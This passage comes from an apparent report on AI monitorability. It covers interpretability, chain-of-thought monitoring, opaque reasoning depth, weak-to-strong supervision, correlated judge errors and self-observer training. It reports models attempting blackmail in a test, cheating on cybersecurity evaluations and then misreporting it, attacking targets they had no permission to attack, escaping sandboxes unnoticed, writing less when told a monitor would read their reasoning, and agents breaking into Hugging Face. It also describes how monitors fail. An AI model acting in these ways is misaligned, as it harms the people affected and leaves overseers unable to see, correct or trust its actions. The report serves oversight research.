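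Suppressing the J-space brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. The J-space is therefore central to silent multi-step reasoning but contributes little to many routine tasks, so its 10% share of the variation does not measure its share of the processing.

### What lies outside the J-space

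In Gurnee and colleagues' results, the dictionary features outside the J-space were mostly low-level ones, such as grammar and bookkeeping. Some of these have names, even if the model doesn't store them in a form ready for speech, so the results don't support the conclusion that the other 90% consists of concepts without words.

In one experiment, Claude broke lines of text at about the right width, so it must have kept track of their length. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this, and replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties had no effect on where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from "46" to "65". People have words for line length, but the model put it into a wordlike form only when the task required it.

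The method also misses some important concepts because it starts from the model's vocabulary. It shows "prompt injection", a type of attack hidden in text that a model reads, as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by computing directions for whole phrases and ranking them against the activations, but this approach still needs candidate phrases. Sometimes the top words make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these cases are noise, concepts without a single-word name, or real content that they failed to recognise.

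Wordlike reasoning is easier to monitor. In a test that gave Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail someone, words such as "leverage" and "fake" appeared in the J-space before the model wrote anything. Removing directions related to being tested raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. A monitor that watched for such words could catch some plans that the model never wrote down. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does.

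These results also count somewhat against premise 2 of the weakening argument, that models come to depend more on concepts that people lack. Exchanging words worked at least as well in the two stronger models as in Haiku. However, three models from one developer can't establish a trend, and all three learned mostly from human text. The questions had intermediate steps with simple names. A question with an unnamed intermediate step would be a better test, but researchers would first have to find such a question.

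### One kind of repair that nobody can define

Some concepts might be learnable only from examples. For instance, after studying several hundred labelled cases, experienced reviewers might be able to recognise which repairs will let attackers in after next year's update.

Developers could run the labelled repairs through a feature dictionary and look for an entry that is active mostly on the dangerous ones. Suppose one entry is active on 90 of 100 dangerous repairs and 2 of 100 safe ones. Developers could use it in a monitor immediately, regardless of its label. The machine-written label might be "changes to date handling", because many of the dangerous repairs involve dates. If newcomers who read that label caught only 55 of 100 dangerous repairs and rejected 50 of 100 safe ones, they would have learned almost nothing from it. If no entry matched, developers could still train a probe on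 the labelled cases.

Developers could also use the examples to train a new word. Suppose 5% of the agent's repairs are normally of the dangerous kind, but this rises to 80% when the request includes the new word and to 30% when it includes the agent's own description of the word instead. The description then produces a third of the increase that the word does, (30 − 5)/(80 − 5), so it leaves out most of the concept. Developers could still use the word to request a repair that is not of this kind. This might help, since Hewitt and colleagues found that their new words worked quite well with negation, although they tested only simple concepts. Developers would also have to keep the word away from anyone who wanted to cause harm.

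A verbalizer could work without labelled cases and might describe the agent's state as "a tidy fix with something postponed". If the same phrase kept appearing for dangerous repairs, it would be a useful clue, even if nobody could explain why it fitted. But the phrase might be part of a private code, and the detail about postponement might be invented. The J-space might contain "later" and "clean", or only words that nobody could connect with the problem. An auditor would have trouble even writing a question for an activation oracle, because they couldn't say what to look for.

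A successful reconstruction or a high score from another model wouldn't show that people could use any of these descriptions. To test a description, the auditors would have to give it to reviewers who had never seen the examples and ask them to sort new repairs. If the reviewers succeeded, the concept would be describable after all. If they failed, the auditors could still give the regulator a name for the dangerous kind of repair, a monitor that detects it, and a set of labelled cases that its staff could use to learn to recognise it.

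## Reading a model's written reasoning

Auditors who can't interpret the repair agent's activations can still read what it writes before it acts. A model that relies on concepts with no human words might still have to put them into human terms when it reasons in writing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Recent tests suggest that written reasoning contributes less to monitorability than it used to.

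A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could catch less than it did last year because models use concepts that English expresses badly, because they need to write less, or because they change the text on purpose. Only the first of these would support the weakening argument, so a drop in what the monitor catches doesn't prove that models think in stranger concepts.

### Why hard tasks need written steps

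Korbak and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks because of how a transformer works. A transformer writes one token at a time, and for each token, information passes up through a fixed number of layers. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed for this token and earlier ones, but nothing from layer 11. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, which the model reads when it produces the next one. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model must write down intermediate results.

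The limit is on the number of successive steps, not the total amount of work. A network can add 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Tracing a fault through a program may not split into parts that can be done at the same time, because the result of one function can decide which function runs next.

But a model that has to write something can still leave out anything incriminating. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* compares such a model to someone plotting a revolution who knows that the secret police will read their notebook, but can still use the notebook for train times and the price of eggs. The repair agent might write pages about where the fault is, which is the hard part, and never write down its decision to rewrite the test.

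The argument also does not establish what the written words mean to the model. Google's Gemma 3 models choose each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token can carry at most 18 bits of information. The architecture does not require the model to use those bits according to the words' English meanings.

### How far a model can compute without writing

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the necessity argument into a number. They break a network's calculation into small steps, each of which combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Steps that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time. An arrangement of steps that computes a function f is a circuit, and the depth of f is the longest chain of dependent steps in the shallowest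 circuit:

depth(f) = min over circuits C of [max over paths P through C of length(P)]

They leave out circuits vastly larger than the network. Otherwise, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input could make a complicated calculation look shallow.

The next step is to mark the points in the calculation that people can read, such as the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the longest calculation between them:

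opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of depth(u, computed from other readable points)

The colour network from the first section is small enough that we can count its steps by hand. Computing a₁ takes one step to multiply the amounts of red, green and blue by their weights, all at once, and two steps to add the three products. The score for green then takes one step to multiply, one to add and one for the ReLU, for a total of six. But the two weighted sums can be merged into roughly −0.5r + g − 0.5b, which takes only four steps including the ReLU. For a large network, nobody can search every circuit for such shortcuts, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in one circuit that they know works, which gives an upper limit on the depth.

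The paper's simplest full example is Gemma 3 1B, a transformer with 26 blocks and 1,152 activations per token. Adding 1,152 numbers in pairs takes 11 rounds, and most of the counts below come from sums like this. T is the number of tokens a block can attend to.

| Part of one block | Steps |
|---|---|
| Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens | 53 + 2 log₂ T |
| A small network applied to each token separately | 28 |
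| Four operations that rescale the activations | 68 |
| Two additions that combine new results with old ones | 2 |
| Total | 151 + 2 log₂ T |

In 22 of the blocks, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, so each block takes 169 steps. The other four can cover the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and take 181 steps each. Reading in a token and choosing the next one add another 48:

(22 × 169) + (4 × 181) + 48 = 4,490

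Doubling the length of the text would add only eight steps. The larger Gemma 3 models, with about 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, have limits of 6,206, 8,754 and 11,662 steps. The largest has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. If models grew only in this way, the reasoning they could do between tokens would increase much more slowly than their size.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that counts the steps automatically, though it overestimates by about 28%. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its internal networks for each token, the program gave 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The comparison is loose because they tested the mixture-of-experts model on a text of 512 tokens and Gemma at its maximum length, but by the hand-derived formula the difference in length accounts for only 128 steps. The number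 of layers matters more, since the mixture-of-experts model has 28 and Gemma has 48.

A low limit restricts how many successive steps a model can take before it writes something. This is only partly reassuring, because a model may learn to do more in those steps.

### Designs that reason in activations

Other designs could let a model reason without writing down its steps. In this table, L is the number of layers, D the number of activations per token, T the number of tokens and C the number of reasoning steps.

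| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes activations from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that feeds its final activations back in, with no tokens in between | L × C × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory of activations | No limit in these terms |

When a model reasons in writing, the logarithms keep the opaque depth low however long the text becomes. But if a model the size of Gemma 3 1B instead reasoned for 1,000 steps by feeding its activations back in, it could perform up to about 4.5 million successive computations before producing anything readable. This figure assumes that people can't read those activations, so the opaque depth would fall if verbalizers or activation oracles became reliable enough for researchers to count the activations as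 readable.

Readable intermediate text doesn't always explain a model's reasoning. A text diffusion model drafts a whole passage and revises it repeatedly, so it does only one revision's worth of computation between readable drafts. But if one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives it as 7, a reader can see that the answer changed without learning why.

Developers have strong reasons to want deeper reasoning, and experts in an earlier AISI study (Taylor et al.) disagreed about whether reasoning in activations will replace written reasoning.

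### What OpenAI has said about Astra's design

Press reports in September 2026 suggested that this shift had already begun. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo “piensa” la IA* (2026) says the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had developed GPT-6 Astra partly with a technique that makes the model more capable but hides its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites the same report for the claim that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before writing a token.

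OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused" but gave no details, according to Infobae. Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat* reports that OpenAI denies that Astra reasons in a hidden layer. The company accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says it did not aim for this.

The reports and the denial conflict less than they seem to. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Astra's system card (OpenAI's safety report on the model) and several OpenAI researchers. It describes Astra as using a small amount of recurrent depth, another name for looping layers, and reports OpenAI's view that this had minimal effect on monitoring. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than changes in architecture.

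Looping increases opaque depth without removing the written reasoning. If Gemma 3 1B ran all 26 of its blocks four times per token, the limit under the same rules would rise from 4,490 steps to 17,816. That is still far below the millions of steps that a fully hidden chain of reasoning would allow.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in later OpenAI research, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. This makes it hard to dismiss architecture altogether. OpenAI's statements contradict the claim that Astra's reasoning is hidden, but they don't rule out that looping contributed, and outsiders must rely on the company's account of how much it did.

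### Words with private meanings

A model could keep writing at length and still become harder to follow if its words stopped meaning what they mean to people. In a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak warned that heavy reinforcement learning might make written reasoning drift from readable English. He said models already use some words in ways of their own, but that it was unclear how much this hampers monitoring.

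Suppose the repair agent often writes "keep the seam" shortly before it makes one of the dangerous repairs that nobody can define. "Seam" might be slang for an ordinary idea, or a verbal habit with no meaning. It might also be the agent's own name for a machine-only concept, in which case the concept would have a word, but people wouldn't know what it meant. A monitor could still search the text for "seam", just as a probe can flag an internal state that nobody can name.

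Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a test for private meanings, which Roger ran in 2025. Researchers replace the model's reasoning with a paraphrase that means the same to a human reader, let the model continue, and measure its performance. For example, if replacing "keep the seam" with "preserve the join" doesn't hurt performance, the model was probably using the phrase's ordinary meaning. If performance drops, the original wording may have carried some other meaning. Unfamiliar phrasing can also cause a drop, so Roger first gave the models a little extra training on both original and paraphrased reasoning. The test can still miss a private meaning, because a paraphraser who doesn't know what "seam" means may leave the word in.

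Most reasoning will probably stay readable for now. Models learn to write from human text, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this still shapes their reasoning more than later training for correct answers does. They warn that this could change if developers greatly scale up the later training. A rise in odd words would be some evidence that a model's concepts had drifted, but they could also drift without any change in its vocabulary.

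### Doing more without writing

The clearest change is in how much models can do without writing anything. In May 2026, AISI described how oversight might erode, and in December it published measurements. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

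One test asks models to solve mathematics problems without writing out their steps, and rates each problem by how long it would take a strong competition mathematics student. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The previous best among models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. If planning is similar to mathematics, Astra might be able to form a plan that would take a person half an hour to work out and leave no trace of it in its text.

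The size of the jump is uncertain. AISI warned that its earlier estimate, produced for Astra's system card, might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. Mathematical problems are also unusually compact, and a model that doesn't write out its reasoning may not do as well with thousands of lines of code.

Part of the increase seems to come from ordinary progress in predicting text, which developers measure by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after initial training reason better without text, and draganover collects further evidence for this. Developers are always trying to lower perplexity, so they will tend to weaken this kind of monitoring even without intending to.

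This is close to the weakening argument's conclusion, but it doesn't depend on that argument's first premise. For example, a person who gets better at mental arithmetic writes less down but still thinks in tens and units.

Models also skip reasoning that they could have written. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each in July 2026 and found that all five sometimes cheated. Some wrote almost nothing about the steps that AISI flagged, because a model controls how much it writes before each action. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Cheating was no more common in stronger models than in weaker ones, so models that get better at working without written reasoning won't necessarily cheat more.

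Developers could accept higher costs to keep more of a model's reasoning visible. The Russian business magazine Инк, in an article on OpenAI's research, says that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which quickly becomes expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

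### Changing the text on request

Even long, readable reasoning is a poor guide for a monitor if the model can control what it writes there. Researchers test this by giving a model a rule about its reasoning, such as a word to avoid, and checking whether the reasoning follows the rule while the model works on a problem. They call the success rate controllability, and a lower rate is better for monitoring.

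In March 2026, OpenAI found that models struggled to control their reasoning even when they knew that someone was monitoring it, and judged the risk to be low. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.2 was told not to write "XOR" but used the word several times, noticed its mistake, and then used it four more times. GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning successfully in only 0.3% of cases when that reasoning ran to 10,000 characters.

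Six months later, OpenAI reported very different figures for Astra. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, from a test with more than 13,000 tasks:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures aren't comparable with the one for GPT-5.4, because control gets harder as the text gets longer. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that the figures may understate the change, since Astra can fit the same thinking into fewer tokens and so has less text to control. In AISI's December tests, recent models were also better than older ones at leaving out specified content, but they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

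The causes are less clear than the trend. In March, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning made reasoning harder to control. By November, Pachocki and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning can make control easier, as can training on text that other models wrote. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues from this reversal that greater intelligence can't fully explain the trend. It suggests that the training data may now contain many discussions of how AI companies monitor reasoning, from which a model could learn what its monitors look for.

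A model that can change its written reasoning will not necessarily do so unasked. AISI gave the models in its tests explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the December report has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. According to Инк, some models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Pachocki and colleagues themselves call both controllability and the ability to work without text imperfect proxies for monitorability.

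The most worrying result didn't depend on such an instruction. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, merely telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning led it to write less. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November system card for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the new model as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

### What readers still find in the text

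Written reasoning has remained useful for investigating incidents after they happen. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside researchers later investigated. Infobae reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one investigation, wrote that it would have been badly hampered without the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had to work out what many agents had been trying to do, and they would have had to guess much more from a record of actions alone.

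Models also still reveal misconduct in their written reasoning. AISI found that Astra attacked targets it had no permission to attack in 29.2% of runs in simulated cybersecurity tests. It often noted the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them, so a monitor wouldn't have needed any new vocabulary to see the problem.

The necessity argument has held up in OpenAI's tests so far. The company found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs to complete a task. OpenAI's deployment monitors read the model's actions as well as the text, and Korbak said they still worked reliably on Astra, although monitors that saw only the text sometimes failed.

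Checking a model's actions only partly makes up for being unable to read its reasoning. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The newest model AISI tested, which it calls DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

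A monitor can also have the right text and still misjudge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked three language models to act as a jury on other models' analyses of security flaws. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On DeepSeek-14B's analyses, it chose the correct verdict out of three 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common verdict would have been correct 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

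In one case, the jury accepted a false claim that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. The functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same null character, so the program reserved enough. Every concept in that argument is in a programming textbook, and a human expert saw the mistake.

In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly detected when a misleading hint had changed a model's answer, although the researchers couldn't isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success doesn't show whether reading the reasoning helped.

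### Which cause the figures support

The mathematics test is good evidence that models need less written reasoning, and the controllability tests are good evidence that they can increasingly change what they write. Neither measures whether the models' concepts are unfamiliar. Astra could do well on both while using only ideas that a competition student would know. Korbak's remark about idiosyncratic words is the closest thing to evidence for the first cause, and he didn't claim that such words had harmed monitoring.

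A better test would hold the other two causes fixed. Researchers could choose tasks too long to do without writing, give the models no instructions about their written reasoning, and ask people to predict each model's next action from that reasoning. If the predictions got worse with each generation of models, and paraphrasing the reasoning did more and more damage, unfamiliar concepts would be a likely explanation. If the predictions stayed as accurate, the decline on other tasks would probably be due to shorter or altered text.

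The distinction matters because developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, which for a given prompt x is

I = average of log₂[P(y | c, x) / P(y | x)]

where c is the reasoning and y is the output. Suppose the repair agent rewrites the tests in half of all jobs. If its reasoning always reveals which half a job belongs to, the probability of the actual output goes from 0.5 to 1 once someone has read it. The ratio is 2, so the reasoning provides one bit of information. If the reasoning reveals nothing, the ratio is 1 and the information is zero.

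Bakker and Anwar's method needs neither labels nor a monitor that the model could learn to fool. They tried it on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by compressing it, and monitorability improved in all three. This is evidence against the idea that monitorability will inevitably decline, though a model degraded on purpose may be easier to repair than one that has become harder to monitor as it grew more capable.

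A model could also get a high score here by writing in a private code, as a verbalizer can when its descriptions are turned back into activations. Bakker and Anwar's monitors got better at predicting unsafe responses, so their models evidently didn't write in a code that the monitors couldn't use. For a model with machine-only concepts, developers would also have to check that people could still follow the reasoning.

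## Using a stronger model as the monitor

People who can't follow a model's reasoning could ask another model to follow it for them. If the repair agent relies on a machine-only concept, a monitor that has formed the same concept might recognise it at once, just as one image classifier can learn from patterns in another's pictures that no person can see. This would answer premise 3 of the weakening argument, because nobody would have to put the concept in human terms. But people would then depend on the monitor's verdict. How much they have to take on trust varies with the kind of monitor:

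| Monitor | Concepts it probably shares with the model | What people take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| An older, weaker model that people have tested thoroughly | The familiar ones and few of the new ones | That it can recognise whatever matters |
| A peer of about the same strength | Many, though different training may leave gaps | That it is honest and makes different mistakes |
| A chain, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one | Most of those in the next model up | That every link held |
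| The model itself | All of them | That it reports accurately on itself |

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Like a person, a weaker monitor may lack the concept, but its labels could still help train a stronger monitor. Suppose the weak model recognises only the crudest of the agent's dangerous repairs. A strong model that already has a concept covering all of them might need only a few rough examples to work out which concept the labels refer to.

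Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this hope at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on these labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well the student could have done. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is the share of the gap between the supervisor and this copy that the student closes. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

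| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | From about 0% with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text without labels |

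Students nearly always beat their supervisors, and larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For the largest student and smallest supervisor, rewarding the student for confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. Results were worst for predicting people's preferences, probably the task closest to an overseer's judgement.

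Burns and colleagues give two reasons why real oversight could be harder than in their experiments. Their student models had already read text by people who were good at these tasks, so the right concepts were probably easy to bring out. Nobody has written such text about a machine-only concept. Future models will also know a great deal about how people judge things, which could make human mistakes easier for them to copy than a small model's mistakes were for these students.

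Later work has found more limits. Theories summarised in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) suggest that a student improves on its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes, and that the gain grows with the disagreement between them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the supervisor has to be fairly good, and that a student that trains for too long starts to copy the supervisor's errors. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

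In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that when the new cases differed from the training cases, plain training often left the strong model worse than its weak supervisors. This is the most troubling result for a monitor of machine-only concepts, which would need to work on unfamiliar cases because people or older models can already label the familiar ones. Their remedy, which uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each, beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar cases. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that its weak and strong models differ only in size, whereas future models may also plan and reason differently.

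### Peers that make the same mistakes

A peer may share more of the model's concepts than a weaker supervisor does, but it may also share the model's blind spots. The earlier estimate that a second monitor could cut a thousand false alarms to about ten depends on the two monitors making unrelated mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

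κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two monitors each judge 90% of cases correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91% of cases, they agree 9 points more than expected, out of a possible 18, so κ is 0.5. Both are then wrong 5.5% of the time. Adding the second monitor therefore cuts undetected mistakes from 10% to 5.5%, rather than to the 1% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

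For questions with several options, Goel and colleagues count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They also use the models' probabilities, not just their top choices. For each question, the observed agreement is the chance that both models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, which is the sum of p₁(o)p₂(o) over the options.

One study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) independently found the same trend. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the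 wrong answers at random. The effect persisted even between models with different developers and designs.

In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, all nine models tested as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

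Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen without any favouritism. A judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one, and it will reject a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Judges therefore overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones. Similarly, a peer of the repair agent might approve a bad repair that it would have made too, and a weaker monitor might raise an alarm about a good repair it doesn't understand.

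Using more judges helps less than one might expect. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 between nine models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. Any number of judges with the same correlation would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when unrelated errors would have produced almost no such cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges on a different task were worth 3.51. Changing the model family, the prompt or the random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors.

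Some of these shared errors may reflect disagreement about the right answer. The nine judges had to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and people often disagree about that. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, but couldn't separate the effect of similar training from the effect of disagreement among the human raters. None of these studies tested monitors looking for deliberate misconduct.

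A developer can improve a panel by choosing members that differ from one another. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes could improve both the panel's accuracy and its independence. This creates a dilemma for machine-only concepts, because the less a monitor resembles the model it checks, the less likely it is to have the concept.

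### Chains of overseers

In a chain of monitors, people check the first model, which checks a slightly stronger one, and so on. Each monitor is meant to be close enough in ability to the next model to understand it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often this would work by having language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it.

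They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has a rating of G in a game and the model it oversees has a rating of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model rated 400 points below its opponent has a 9% chance. Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when extra ability no longer helps.

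| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Overseen model | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseer | 9.4% |

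Success generally falls as the gap grows. Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. All four figures are extrapolations, since the general ratings of the models in the study span only 274 points.

Engels and colleagues then worked out when a chain would do better than a single overseer. If every point of general ability adds one point to both kinds of game rating, the chance that all n links hold is

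p(n) = [1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400)]⁻ⁿ

where g is the general gap between the first overseer and the final model, and d is the gap between their ratings in the game. Take g = 500 and d = 300. The game gap is 200 points smaller than the general one, which means that an overseer would have a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent.

| Links | Opponent's lead in each link | Chance that each link holds | Chance that all hold |
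|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |

Adding one intermediate model helps because it makes both steps much easier. A third link makes each step easier still but adds another chance to fail. Without the 200-point advantage, d would also be 500, and a second link would lower the chance of success from 5.3% to 3.7%. So a chain helps only if overseeing is easier than escaping oversight for models of equal ability. Even the best chain in this example fails more than 80% of the time.

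The formula assumes that the links are independent, but a mistake that one model passes to the next could weaken every later link. It also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won. People can examine only the first few links and have to infer the rest.

The training experiments by Burns and colleagues give similarly mixed evidence. When they passed chess labels through a series of increasingly large models, with each model training the next, the largest students learned much more than when the smallest supervisor trained them directly. The same approach brought only small gains on language questions and none on predicting people's preferences.

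### Asking the model about itself

The model itself is the monitor most likely to share all of its concepts. Asking it what it did is unreliable, because developers rarely train models to report their own misbehaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a way to train a separate "observer" role inside Qwen3.6-27B. Like the second persona in *Split Personality Training*, the observer can use the model's internal states directly. Training rewards it only for accurate answers about the assistant, the role that talks to users.

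In the first stage, the observer learned from about 45,000 examples. Some asked it to predict something about the assistant's next reply. In others, the assistant had secret instructions to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to answer questions about the reply without seeing those instructions. In the second stage, the observer practised reasoning about changes to a prompt. If it predicted that a behaviour would occur with probability p, and the behaviour occurred in a share y of fresh replies, its reward was 1 − (p − y)². A prediction of 70% for a behaviour that occurred 20% of the time would receive a reward of 0.75. Throughout both stages, additional training kept the assistant's own behaviour close to the original.

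The researchers then tested the observer on misconduct that is hard to see in the text. In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong not to tip when collecting food, and said they thought it was. The assistant agreed. Without the user's opinion, it had said the opposite in 14 of 15 replies, so the researchers knew that it was giving in to the user. The table shows how often each method gave a bad case a higher score than a good one, averaged over five kinds of test, where 0.5 is guessing:

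| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Another, much larger model reading the text | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

The researchers trained two larger outside models on the observer's examples to see whether access to the model's internal computation mattered. Both scored below 0.69. This comparison may exaggerate the observer's advantage, because the outside model in the table scored far higher without that training, about 0.08 below the observer.

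When the observer reasoned before answering, its average fell to 0.823, level with the larger outside model. The researchers suspect that stating a single percentage loses information contained in the observer's internal probabilities. On a separate test of predicting details of the assistant's replies, the observer got 63% right and an activation oracle got 71%.

Training the observer also made the assistant easier for every other method to monitor on average, though most methods got worse at detecting cheating on programming tasks. The test for such cheating had only 40 cases, so it is hard to know how meaningful that decline is. The study used only one model and yes-or-no style judgements, and it didn't include models with hidden goals.

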